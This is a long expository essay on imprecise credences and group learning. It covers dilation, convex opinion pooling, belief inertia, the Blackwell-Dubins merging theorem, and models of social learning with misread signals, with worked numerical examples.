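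The proof extends the averaging argument behind Aumann's theorem. Once the announcements stop conveying information, agent 1 has the same interval, $[l_1, u_1]$, in every remaining group. Each member's credence given $C$ is an average of its credences in those groups, which all lie between $l_1$ and $u_1$, so the interval given $C$ must lie inside $[l_1, u_1]$. If it is any narrower, agent 1's evidence dilates the claim, so without dilation the two intervals are equal. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, so both agents have the interval given $C$. With a single prior, every interval shrinks to a point and the argument becomes Aumann's.

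Agents can agree despite dilation. If agent 2 saw the column in the grid, both agents would hold [1/3, 2/3], although each would be less precise than someone who had seen nothing.

Two agents' intervals can match even if their sets of credences differ, since one set might have a gap where the other has none. Zhang and colleagues show that the sets also match if the shared credal set is closed and connected, meaning roughly that it includes its boundary and comes in one piece.

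Some credal sets rule out dilation. A density ratio set starts with a baseline distribution, multiplies the weight of each state by any factor between 1 and some limit $k$, and rescales the total to 1. The upper odds of a claim are then always $k$ times the baseline odds, and the lower odds are the baseline odds divided by $k$. Evidence can't raise the baseline odds under every possible result, so it can't raise the upper odds under every result either. With a uniform baseline and $k = 2$, both agents in the grid hold [1/3, 2/3]. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that these sets are immune to dilation, and Zhang and colleagues use that result to show that agents who share such a set always reach full agreement. Whether imprecise agents can fail to agree therefore depends on the shape of their prior set as well as its width.

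### Whether dilation is a defect

Roger White considers dilation a decisive objection to imprecise credences. In a case that Pedersen and Wheeler discuss, someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a coin of unknown bias, and tells the agent only whether the results match. Hearing that they match widens the agent's credence that the fair coin landed heads from 0.5 to almost the whole of [0, 1], and so does hearing that they don't. It seems absurd that an agent's credence about a fair coin could become so imprecise because it heard whether the result matched that of a coin it knows nothing about.

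James Joyce, another philosopher, replies that the announcement is highly relevant. If the mystery coin lands heads 90% of the time, a match raises the credence in heads on the fair coin to 0.9 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.1. If the mystery coin lands heads 10% of the time, the effects reverse. The agent has no idea whether the announcement is evidence for or against heads, and the wide interval represents that ignorance. The arithmetic supports Joyce, because for a bias of $\beta$ the credence after a match is exactly $\beta$, so it could stay at 0.5 throughout the set only if the agent already knew that the mystery coin was fair.

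Pedersen and Wheeler trace dilation to failures of independence. They build on Seidenfeld and Wasserman's proof that, for every possible result, the claim and the result must be negatively correlated under the priors at the low end of the widened interval and positively correlated under those at the high end. In the grid, agent 1's credence of 1/3 in the claim given row 1 comes from the prior with the spare probability on w2. That prior gives row 1 a probability of 0.6 and the claim 0.4, but their joint probability is 0.2, lower than the 0.24 that independence would give. If the claim and the evidence were independent under every prior in the set, dilation would be impossible.

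They also claim a complete characterization, in which dilation occurs exactly when all members close to the two ends have these correlations. The condition is necessary, but it doesn't seem to be sufficient. Consider a credal set made up of two probability functions and all mixtures of them, and a signal that reads "yes" or "no":

| | Probability of "yes" | Credence after "yes" | Credence after "no" | Credence before the signal |
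|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Function B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The correlations near both ends have the required signs for either reading. But "yes" moves the interval from [0.18, 0.55] to [0.3, 0.9]. Because this raises the lower end, the signal doesn't dilate the claim.

Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each partly right about the mystery coin. They distinguish complete independence, which must hold for every member of the credal set, from epistemic irrelevance, which requires only that the evidence leave the lower and upper probabilities unchanged. They argue that the announcement can be irrelevant to the agent's estimate, as White says, even if the announcement and the toss are dependent, as Joyce says. They call dilation "improper" when an agent knows that the evidence is irrelevant but uses a credal set that doesn't reflect this.

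This distinction is useful for wide intervals, but it is hard to see how it helps with the fair coin. The agent's initial interval for the coin is the single point 0.5. That interval can stay unchanged only if every member stays at 0.5, and then the toss and the announcement are completely independent.

*Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (2020) helps to separate the cases by measuring how far apart the members of a set are over all events, instead of over one claim. The distance between two members is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and distention occurs when the greatest distance in the set grows whatever the evidence is. Walley's two tosses produce dilation without distention. Before the second toss, one member was already certain that the tosses would match and another was certain that they wouldn't, so the greatest distance was already at its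 maximum of 1. The second toss only turned ignorance about how the tosses were connected into ignorance about the first toss.

In the grid, the greatest distance between members rises from 1/5 to 1/3, so they do move further apart. Joyce's defence is harder to apply here, because the widening depends on allowing all the spare probability to lie in whichever row agent 1 sees. Allowing this is reasonable if the spare probability represents an error in the prior that could be anywhere, but less so if the agents know that any error is spread evenly.

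*Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models dilation persists even as the amount of data grows without limit. Dilation is different from belief inertia, in which the interval hardly moves.

### What the agents would have to exchange

Sending the full set of credences for the claim, not just its two ends, would not help the agents in the grid, because agent 1's set is the same in both rows. Agent 1 could report the row instead. The agents would then have the same prior set and evidence, so their credences would have to match. They would agree on [1/3, 2/3], which is less precise than agent 2's earlier credence.

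Agent 1 could also reveal the row by reporting a single credence along with the prior that produced it. The prior with the spare probability on w2 gives the claim a credence of 1/3 in row 1 and 1/2 in row 2, so agent 2 could infer the row. The interval doesn't show which prior produced which posterior. But this method works only if both agents can identify individual members of the shared set.

Another option is to ignore some evidence, as do the "dilation-averse" agents that Zhang and colleagues describe. These agents disregard any evidence that would dilate the claim and otherwise update as usual, so they can't have a standing disagreement about its lower or upper probability. In the grid, agent 1 would return to [2/5, 3/5], but it would be disregarding a fact that rules out half the states and might matter a great deal for some other claim.

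None of these exchanges makes the agents more certain. To become more certain, they need evidence about how the signal and the claim are related, such as a record of past cases. If Walley's two tosses had matched on 90 of 100 earlier occasions, heads on the second toss would support a credence of about 0.9 in heads on the first, instead of the interval [0, 1].

Two language models that report "40% to 60%" and "33% to 67%" are in a worse position than the agents in the theorem, because neither has an explicit credal set that the other could consult. A receiver can't tell whether the wider range reflects scarce evidence, conflicting evidence or dilation. The models would have to send the evidence itself, along with any information they have about how often that kind of evidence has accompanied a true claim.

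## A group whose range of opinion does not narrow

A range of credences can describe the opinion of a whole group as well as that of one agent. If three agents give a claim credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the group can report the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of choosing a single number, so it doesn't have to decide whose opinion counts most. But the interval may stay just as wide after a lot of evidence, even when every member is learning from it.

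### Keeping every member's opinion

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, defend a rule called convex pooling. It represents the group's opinion as a credal set, which contains each member's probability function and every weighted average of those functions. For any one claim, this gives an interval from the lowest credence in the group to the highest, even if each member has a single precise credence.

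Part of their case comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished the consensus that people reach at the end of an inquiry from the common ground they need at the start. Members at 0.2 and 0.8 could adopt the average, 0.5, but neither believes it and no new evidence supports it. They already agree that the credence should be no lower than 0.2 and no higher than 0.8, and the interval expresses that agreement. Levi keeps the averages in between because they are possible compromises. This is disputable because an average can introduce a correlation that no member believes in.

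The other part of the case is mathematical. Suppose both members see a favourable signal that is 70% accurate. The member with a credence of 0.2 moves to 0.37, and the member with a credence of 0.8 moves to 0.90. The group could pool these new credences, or it could pool the old ones first and then update the result.

| | Learn, then pool | Pool, then learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.64 | 0.70 |
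| Convex pooling | 0.37 to 0.90 | 0.37 to 0.90 |

The order of pooling and updating matters for the average but not for the convex pool. Updating a weighted average of the members' probability functions on evidence gives a weighted average of their updated functions, with the weights shifted toward those that made the evidence more probable. This shift doesn't affect the convex pool because the pool contains every possible weighting.

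A group that gets different answers from the two orders can be exploited, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*. Someone who controls when the evidence comes out could choose the order that suits them, and a bookmaker could set bets before and after the evidence comes out that together guarantee the group a loss. Convex pooling avoids this problem, preserves unanimous opinions, and keeps a claim's probability the same however finely the group divides up the alternatives. Some single-number rules, including a weighted geometric average, also avoid the problem, but none of the standard ones meets all three conditions.

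The result assumes that all members see the evidence and agree on how probable it is under each hypothesis. If only the member at 0.8 sees the signal, the pool becomes [0.2, 0.90] instead of [0.37, 0.90]. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this a virtue, because evidence that only one member has is not yet common ground. But it makes convex pooling a poor way to combine private evidence. If ten agents start at 0.5 and each receives an independent favourable signal of accuracy 0.7, they all move to 0.7 and the pool is also 0.7, although their combined evidence supports 0.9998. To reach 0.9998, they would have to share the signals before pooling.

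Convex pooling also gives a group no benefit from its size. Karge notes in *Taming Dilation in Imprecise Pooling* that a new member can only widen the interval or leave it unchanged. If the group's interval is [0.2, 0.8], adding a member at 0.6 leaves it unchanged and adding one at 0.9 widens it to [0.2, 0.9], however well informed the new member is. The interval can narrow only if evidence brings the members' credences closer together.

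### Eighty heads in a hundred tosses

Whether evidence does this depends on the members' priors, as a coin of unknown bias shows. Suppose each member's prior over the coin's chance of heads is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). The numbers *a* and *b* act like heads and tails that the member has already counted, so its credence that the next toss will land heads is $m = a/(a+b)$. Let $s = a+b$ be the size of this imaginary record. After $k$ heads in $n$ real tosses, the member's credence is

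$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = \frac{s}{s+n}\,m + \frac{n}{s+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

This is a weighted average of the member's original credence and the observed frequency of heads. The larger $s$ is, the more slowly the member's credence changes, because it takes $s$ tosses for the evidence to count as much as the original credence.

Three groups watch the same coin tosses, 80% of which land heads. In each group, the members' initial credences cover the whole range between 0 and 1. The groups differ only in how stubborn their members can be.

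| Stubbornness allowed | Before any tosses | After 100 tosses | After 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 2$ for every member | 0 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $s$ up to 1,000 | 0 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

All three groups start with the same interval, so we can't use it to predict how they will respond. Their response depends on the strongest prior each group admits. If no member's $s$ exceeds $S$, the interval after $n$ tosses is at most $S/(S+n)$ wide. With $S = 1{,}000$, it could take 9,000 tosses to guarantee a width of 0.1 or less.

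The group with no limit on its members' stubbornness has belief inertia. Each member would eventually approach the coin's true chance of heads. But after any number of tosses, there are still members near every credence between 0 and 1 who are so stubborn that they have hardly moved.

A group of real agents is finite, so it has a most stubborn member, and if all its members have Beta priors, its interval must eventually narrow. Strict inertia requires an infinite set of priors, or members that are certain from the start and so never move. But a finite group's interval can narrow extremely slowly. Suppose nine members have $s = 2$ and the tenth has a Beta(10, 990) prior, which gives heads a credence of 0.01. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the nine are all close to 0.8, but the tenth has reached only 0.08, so the group's interval is still about [0.08, 0.80].

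This matters if the group acts on its interval. Suppose a group bets on heads only when every member's credence is above 0.5. None of the three groups in the table bets before the first toss. After 100 tosses, the group with a limit of $s = 2$ bets, because its lowest credence is 0.78. The group with a limit of 1,000 still doesn't bet, because its lowest is 0.07. It would need about 1,670 tosses in total, at the same rate of heads, before it bet. Until then, it acts as if it had ignored the coin. The group with no limit never bets. A group with any limit below 60 would bet after the first 100 tosses.

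If the rule required only one member to be above 0.5, all three groups would have bet on heads before seeing any tosses, so relaxing it this way would not make them more responsive to evidence.

### How widespread inertia is

Joyce, who defended imprecise credences against White's objection, considered a way to restore learning in the coin case. The agent would exclude any prior that rules out a whole range of biases, and would admit only priors whose initial credence in heads lies between two moderate limits. *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, by Vallinder, proves that this doesn't work. Suppose the original credences lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with no limit on $s$. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the least stubborn members of the credal set have moved almost to 0.8 and the most stubborn have hardly moved, so the interval has widened to [0.4, 0.8]. The theorem shows that, however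 the coin lands, every credence in the original interval is still some member's credence afterwards.

Vallinder seems to be mistaken in suggesting that a different restriction would allow learning, that neither *a* nor *b* can be more than some fixed multiple of the other. This limits the ratio of *a* to *b*, and therefore the original credence, but learning requires a limit on their sum. If the multiple is 4, the original credences run from 0.2 to 0.8, and Beta(1,000,000, 4,000,000) is an acceptable prior. A member with that prior is still at 0.2 after the 80 heads. Vallinder's own proof uses priors that satisfy this restriction.

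His main claim is that inertia affects almost every belief. He is arguing against a view he attributes to Joyce, that a credal set should contain exactly the probability functions compatible with the agent's evidence. An agent with no evidence can exclude very little. If it knew a claim had a chance of 0.3, it would have to give the claim a credence of 0.3, but that requirement has no effect until it learns the chance. Similarly, it may infer a chance of 0.5 from a coin's symmetry only once it knows the coin is symmetrical. Its initial credence interval for any claim that could be true or false therefore runs from 0 to 1.

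Vallinder then asks what could narrow that interval. Observed frequencies can't, for the reason the coin illustrates. Learning the chance directly would help, but agents seldom can. To argue from a coin's symmetry, the agent must also know that the time of day and the size of the coin don't affect how it lands. That knowledge comes from physical theories, for which its interval again runs from 0 to 1. The agent could defer to an expert, but its interval for whether that person is an expert also runs from 0 to 1. That leaves evidence that logically entails the claim or its negation. The agent can still make some comparisons, such as judging four heads in a row more probable than five, but it can't learn from experience in any ordinary sense.

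The argument is convincing if only evidence may exclude a prior. A group of existing agents isn't committed to that principle, because it contains whichever agents happen to belong to it. A developer who tries to be fair by including an agent for every view that the evidence permits is much closer to the position Vallinder attacks.

### Replies to the problem

Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case. He writes, in a passage that Vallinder quotes, that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires prior views about what the data would show. Hibshman and Weninger (2021) report in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* that Walley takes a similar position and thinks inertia is just what follows from starting with totally imprecise credences.

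But the members of the coin group all agree that a head makes further heads more probable, and the group's interval leaves this out. Let $X$ be the coin's unknown chance of heads. A member's credence in heads is $E[X]$ before the first toss and $E[X^2]/E[X]$ after one head. The second number is larger unless the member is already certain of the chance. The members disagree only about how much larger it is.

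The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues instead that an interval from 0 to 1 doesn't represent a legitimate state of mind, so no agent should start there. Her example is an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. Each green marble drawn and replaced multiplies the odds that all are green by 10. If the interval starts as everything between 0 and 1, then for any run of green marbles it contains a prior probability low enough to cancel the run. If it starts as [0.01, 0.99], four green marbles raise the lower end to 0.99.

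Rinard's proposal works for the urn because there are only two hypotheses, so a member's credence in one of them determines its whole prior. It doesn't work for the coin, because a member's credence in heads is an average over many possible biases, and Vallinder's theorem shows that limits on this average still allow members to be arbitrarily stubborn.

Another worry about the proposal is that its lower limit is arbitrary, since nothing in the evidence favours 0.01 over 0.001. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* raises this objection on behalf of those who think only evidence should shape belief. The paper adds that an agent whose credence in heads on each toss can't exceed 0.99 must think a long enough run of heads very improbable, although it has no evidence against one. That is true if every member treats the tosses as independent, since 0.99 to the power of 500 is less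 than 0.01. But a member could give a credence of 0.99 to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, and would then give at least 0.99 to a run of any length. So the arbitrary limit is the more serious worry. The paper's solution is to adopt the philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory, in which a probability is an objective relation between the evidence and a claim.

*Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss, 2020) proposes banning inertia directly. Moss distinguishes rules that apply to each probability function in a credal set from "global" rules that apply to the set as a whole, much as a group of people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone. Philosophers commonly take it as basic that a rational agent with precise credences must be open-minded. Moss argues that the same principle forbids an inert credal set, so we need not find fault with any particular member.

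The coin example supports her diagnosis, because every member of the group with no limit on $s$ learns from the tosses, yet the group's range of opinion does not narrow. A developer who tested such agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. But the ban on inertia gives little guidance about which limit to choose. Limits on $s$ of 2, 1,000 and a billion all prevent inertia, but with a limit of a billion the range would barely narrow over the first few million tosses.

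Evidence could also determine which members to remove. Vallinder mentions a rule that discards any probability function under which the observed evidence had a probability below some threshold. A very stubborn member at 0.5 assigns a probability of about 4 in 10 billion to 80 heads in 100 tosses, whereas a member with a Beta(1, 1) prior assigns it about 1 in 100. A threshold between those figures would remove only the first member.

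Vallinder objects that the order of the evidence can affect who survives and that the rule may remove everyone. The second problem can easily arise from how the group describes its evidence. If it uses the exact sequence of heads and tails instead of the total number of heads, even a member certain that the chance of heads is 0.8 gave that evidence a probability of only about 2 in 10²². The same threshold would then remove every member, although the tosses are the same. Comparing each member with the best predictor avoids this, because the ratio of their probabilities is the same under either description. The group must still decide how badly a member can predict before being removed, and the evidence alone does not settle that.

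A gentler approach is to keep all the members but give them different weights. Hibshman and Weninger do this with higher-order credal sets, which contain probability functions over the probability functions in the original set. In their example, an urn holds 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Each original function assumes fixed proportions, so drawing a red ball and putting it back doesn't change its credence that the next ball will be red. A higher-order function can shift weight towards urns with more red balls. Hibshman and Weninger conjecture that, at higher and higher orders, almost all the functions behave like a single prior spread evenly over the possible urns. Drawing one red ball would then raise the credence in red from 1/3 to just over 1/2.

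They support the conjecture with simulations but have not proved it. If it is true, weights remove inertia but also almost all the imprecision, since the agent ends up with what is in effect one precise prior. Weights also don't help a group that acts only when every member is above 0.5, because under that rule a member with a tiny weight counts as much as any other.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, gives another reason not to tolerate inertia. If credences can be inert, an agent's beliefs may depend on whether it became aware of a possibility before or after it received the evidence, and Xu finds this hard to accept. For example, one agent might consider the hypothesis that all the marbles are green, start with a credence interval from 0 to 1, and still have that interval after seeing 20 green marbles. Another might first think of the hypothesis after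 seeing those 20 marbles and form a high credence based on them. The two agents would have the same evidence and hypotheses but different beliefs. The second agent could avoid this by asking what it would have believed if it had thought of the hypothesis earlier, but then its interval would also stay at 0 to 1.

### Rules that can narrow the range

A group can change how it combines its members' opinions instead of changing their priors. The simplest alternative to convex pooling is to keep only the credences that every member's interval includes. Adding members can then narrow the result but never widen it, and if two members' intervals don't overlap, no credences are left.

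Karge studies a less drastic rule called Voting for Bins. The group divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and each agent votes for the bin that overlaps most with its own interval. The bin with the most votes becomes the group's opinion. In the coin example, with four bins, the other nine members would vote for the bin from 0.75 to 1 and outvote the stubborn tenth.

Larger groups can use narrower bins. In Karge's example, 150 agents have an average probability of approving the right bin that is 0.4 higher than for any wrong one. One time in ten, an agent copies an opinion leader who is right 70% of the time. The group can then use 52 bins, each about 0.02 wide, and still have at least a 90% chance of choosing the right one. With 50 agents, the same formula allows only two bins. But the advantage is unlikely to stay at 0.4 as the bins get narrower, because an agent that can tell a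 probability of 0.8 from one of 0.3 may not be able to tell 0.80 from 0.82. The method also assumes that the claim has a true probability for the agents to find.

Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, found that a group can learn better if its members sometimes become less certain. Each simulated agent's belief is the set of possible worlds it hasn't ruled out, with no probabilities attached. A world specifies whether each of several propositions is true. In one of their illustrations, a search team wants to know whether there are casualties at each of two locations, so there are four possible worlds.

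In each round, agents look for evidence about the propositions they are unsure of and find it at a rate $\rho$, though the evidence can be wrong. Pairs of agents then merge their beliefs at a rate $\sigma$. How they merge depends on how similar their beliefs are, which Liu and colleagues measure by dividing the number of worlds in both agents' belief sets by the number in either.

If the similarity is greater than a threshold $\gamma$, both agents adopt only the worlds they share. Otherwise, both adopt all the worlds that either considers possible. With $\gamma = 0$, which Liu and colleagues call precise fusion, agents keep only the shared worlds whenever there are any. With $\gamma = 1$, they always keep all the worlds from both beliefs, so merging never makes a belief more precise, just as in convex pooling.

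Suppose there are casualties at both locations. One agent correctly believes there are casualties at the first and is unsure about the second. Another mistakenly believes there are none at the second and is unsure about the first. Of the three worlds that at least one agent considers possible, they share only the one with casualties at the first location alone, so their similarity is 1/3. Under precise fusion, both agents become certain of that world, which is false, and stop looking for evidence because they are no longer unsure of anything. If $\gamma$ is 1/2, they keep all three worlds, including the true one, and continue to search both locations.

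Liu and colleagues analysed the model with equations and simulations of individual agents. When most of the population started with strongly mistaken beliefs, some imprecision in merging made the group more accurate across a range of conditions. When agents merged only rarely, the group learned well regardless of the initial beliefs, the noise in the evidence or the value of $\gamma$. Earlier research found that imprecise merging worked best when agents merged often relative to how often they received noisy evidence. Frequent merging may spread a mistake before new evidence can correct it, which would explain this result. In other studies that Liu and colleagues review, possibility theory, which uses upper and lower probabilities, did better than a similar probabilistic model when evidence was scarce. Developers have used related methods to help swarms of robots agree on a place to gather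 or a direction to move.

Inertia doesn't arise in this model because evidence removes possibilities altogether. An agent that receives a report of casualties at the second location rules out every world without casualties there, and it has no prior that could outweigh the report. This is the exception in Vallinder's argument, where even a maximally imprecise agent learns from evidence that entails a claim or its negation. But the agents treat a noisy report as if it were certain, so one false report can eliminate the true world. With imprecise merging, an agent that has wrongly ruled out a world can get it back from another that hasn't.

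## Agents that read the same evidence differently

When the members of a group have precise credences, their average credence can stay the same even though every member learns from the evidence. Whether it does depends on how the members read the evidence, that is, on the likelihood ratio each assigns to it.

### An average that does not move

In the comparison of pooling rules, members at 0.2 and 0.8 both gave a signal a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and their average rose from 0.50 to 0.64. Different priors can't prevent such a rise. If every member uses the same ratio $L > 1$, a member at $p$ moves to

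$$\frac{pL}{pL + 1 - p}$$

which is higher than $p$ unless $p$ is 0 or 1. Every credence goes up, so the average does too. The rise may be tiny if the members are nearly certain. Members at 0.001 and 0.999 would raise their average only from 0.500 to 0.501, but ten independent signals of this strength would take the lower one to 0.83.

Members who read the same evidence differently can change their beliefs without changing the group's average. Suppose two members each give a claim a probability of 0.5. One thinks a new document is three times as probable if the claim is true, and the other thinks it is three times as probable if the claim is false. Their likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/3, so they move to 0.75 and 0.25, and the average stays at 0.5. After ten independent documents read this way, one member is practically certain that the claim is true and the other that it is false. Someone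 who sees only the average, which is still 0.5, can't distinguish this group from one that ignored all ten documents. This differs from belief inertia, where the range of opinion stays wide because some members hardly move.

The exact cancellation depends on both members starting at 0.5. If they start at 0.2, the same ratios take them to 0.43 and 0.08, and their average rises to 0.25. The update leaves their average log-odds unchanged wherever they start, because one adds log 3 and the other subtracts it.

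Members may read the same evidence in opposite ways because they have different priors about something other than the claim, such as whether the source is truthful. Suppose a source either always tells the truth or always lies, and one member's credence that it is truthful is 0.75 while the other's is 0.25. When the source reports that the claim is true, the report has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the first member and 1/3 for the second, although both apply Bayes' rule correctly. So when members have different priors, their average credence can rise only if they disagree about the claim and not about the source. Repeating the report leaves the members at 0.75 and 0.25, since a liar would repeat it just as reliably.

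### When opinions merge

These two members agree completely about what the source will say next. In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that agents who see the same data will, under one condition, eventually agree about future data in this way. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives the theorem and a proof. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two agents' probabilities for an endless stream of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ The distance between their predictions after $n$ observations is

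$$d_n = \sup_A \left|P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right|$$

which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event $A$ in the stream. The condition, called absolute continuity, is that $Q$ gives probability 0 to everything to which $P$ gives probability 0. The theorem says that $d_n$ then shrinks to 0 with probability 1, as judged by $Q$. If the condition also holds the other way round, both agents are certain that their predictions will merge.

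The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents assigned to the data so far, $Z_n = Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)/P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Under $P$ this ratio is a martingale, and under the theorem's condition it converges to a positive limit with probability 1 under $Q$. If the agents kept making different predictions, new data would keep changing the ratio, so once it has settled, their predictions must be nearly the same.

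QuantEcon illustrates this with a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. The sceptic's Beta(1, 8) prior gives heads a probability of 0.11, and the optimist's Beta(8, 1) prior gives it 0.89. After a simulated 600 tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, both assign a probability of about 0.64 to heads on the next toss. But $d_n$ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, so the agents can still differ considerably about a finer question, such as whether the long-run frequency of heads will exceed 0.64. Under these priors $d_n$ is roughly $5.85/\sqrt{n}$, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01.

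Merging fails if the agents rule out different things. Suppose one is certain that the chance of heads is 0.3 and the other that it is 0.7. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but the first gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of 0.3 and the second gives it probability 0, and no number of tosses will change either probability.

The truthful-or-lying source satisfies the condition, but its listeners' beliefs remain at 0.75 and 0.25. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers only events that the data will eventually reveal, and the source's reports never reveal whether the claim is true.

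### Slight doubts about what the signals mean

A source that might be a habitual liar is an extreme case. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that much smaller doubts can have the same effect. In their main example, two agents want to know whether the state is A or B, and both see the same long series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. If both know exactly how often each signal occurs in each state, they learn the state and agree. The economists then make each agent slightly unsure of those frequencies.

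For example, agent 1 has a prior of 1/3 for state A and expects 70% of the signals to be *a* if A is true and 30% if B is true. It is 99% confident that these figures are right to within half a percentage point, and assigns the other 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative and could have any frequency. Agent 2 has a prior of 2/3 for A and the same confidence in its figures, but expects 72% if A is true and 28% if B is true. Suppose exactly 70% of the signals turn out to be *a*.

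| Signals seen | Agent 1's credence in A | Agent 2's credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | over 0.999 | 0.67 |

After 100 signals, agent 2 can easily attribute the difference between 70% and 72% to chance, but after 100,000 it can't. It therefore concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to its prior. Both agents now expect 70% of future signals to be *a*, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but their credences in A will remain a third apart.

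Smaller doubts delay the split but don't prevent it, as long as the two narrow ranges of expected frequencies don't overlap. Each agent is nearly certain beforehand that it will learn the state and that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model in which agents know the signal frequencies exactly, some vanishingly small doubt of this general kind produces lasting disagreement. They also prove that agents with small enough doubts will be close together for a long period before they diverge. Finding that two agents agree after a few hundred signals therefore doesn't show that they will keep agreeing.

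More signals could make agent 2 less confident. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue in every building in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

The result depends on how quickly an agent's probability for a frequency falls with distance from the expected one. If it falls slowly, as in a power law, a surprising frequency provides only limited evidence about the state. Suppose the probability is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and an agent that expects 72% in state A and 28% in state B sees 60%. A frequency of 60% is then about $(0.32/0.12)^2 \approx 7$ times as probable in state A as in state B, and the ratio stays near 7 however narrow the doubt becomes. With the thinner tails of a normal distribution, the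 ratio grows without limit as the doubt narrows, and the agents still come to agree. The theorem therefore establishes that shared evidence need not produce a common prior, but not that disagreement is the usual outcome.

### Good learners that stay uncertain together

In these examples the agents see the same signals but not each other's credences. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network in which communication between agents makes matters worse instead of correcting their misreadings.

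At each step, every agent updates on a private signal by Bayes' rule, then averages the result with its neighbours' previous credences. In one simulation, 100 agents received signals that were right 80% of the time but treated them as right 90% of the time. They therefore gave a favourable signal a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of the correct 4. An agent alone would still learn the truth, because favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones by four to one. The connected agents never became jointly certain of it. When they relied mostly on their neighbours, they reached a noisy consensus. When they relied mostly on themselves, their average credence in the truth stayed high, but a few agents always had low credences.

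This happens because averaging gives too much weight to the agents who have just been misled. Suppose ten agents all have a credence of 0.001 in the falsehood. Eight see a favourable signal and drop to about 0.0001, while two see an unfavourable one and rise to about 0.009. Most of the agents moved the right way, but the average nearly doubles, to 0.0019, because averaging adds the credences together and the two misled agents dominate the sum. An agent alone multiplies these changes over time, so eight divisions by 9 easily outweigh two multiplications by 9.

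Near certainty, the average doubt would stay level with a correct reading of 80%, but would fall by a sixth with a cautious reading of 60% if each agent used only its own updated credence. Liu, Yan and colleagues prove that networks of such cautious agents learn the truth, though more slowly than better-informed agents would on their own. In another simulation, 90 cautious agents also brought 10 agents that read the signals backwards to the truth, unless every agent gave too much weight to its own view.

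The paper also claims that any connected network of overconfident readers stays uncertain, which seems too strong. The proof shows that expected doubt rises when the agents are close to the truth, but the same is true of a lone agent, which learns the truth anyway. Two agents that each gave 99.9% of the weight to their own updated credence should still learn it too. The simulations support the claim for large networks, where there are nearly always some agents that have just been misled. Averaging log-odds instead of credences removes the problem, as Liu, Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because agents then combine their changes as a lone agent does.

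### Sharing a reading along with a belief

Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, use log-odds averaging and also let agents influence one another's interpretations. Each agent has a credence in each hypothesis and an interpretation of it, meaning the signals the agent would expect if the hypothesis were true. Agents pool interpretations over one network and credences over another, then use the pooled interpretation to update on a private signal. They never revise an interpretation based on the data.

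The interpretations converge to a single shared one, a weighted geometric average in which the most influential agents count most. The group then becomes certain of the hypothesis with the highest "group confidence":

$$C(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \sum_s f_i(s)\,\log\frac{f_i(s)}{l^*(s \mid \theta)}$$

Here $w_i$ is agent $i$'s influence in the belief network, $f_i(s)$ is how often it sees signal $s$, and $l^*(s \mid \theta)$ is the probability of $s$ under hypothesis $\theta$ according to the shared interpretation. The inner sum measures how badly the hypothesis predicts the agent's data, and is 0 for a perfect match. The odds against a lower-scoring hypothesis grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in scores.

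In the running example, two communities are deciding whether a vaccine works. In both, 70% of people are vaccinated, so if the vaccine is ineffective, 30% of severe cases should be among the unvaccinated.

| Share of severe cases among the unvaccinated | Community 1 | Community 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 30% | 70% |
| Expected if the vaccine works | 70% | 95% |
| Expected if it doesn't | 30% | 20% |

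Community 2 has 5/8 of the influence over beliefs and 9/10 of the influence over interpretations. If the communities share only beliefs, the scores are −0.33 for "works" and −0.36 for "doesn't work", so both decide that the vaccine works. If they also share interpretations, both come to expect that, with a working vaccine, about 94% of severe cases will be among the unvaccinated. The scores become −0.68 and −0.36, and both decide that it doesn't work, because Community 1's data are much stronger evidence against the vaccine when judged by Community 2's demanding standard. The group also reaches this verdict about ten times faster than the opposite one, so its speed and unanimity don't show whether it has read the evidence well.

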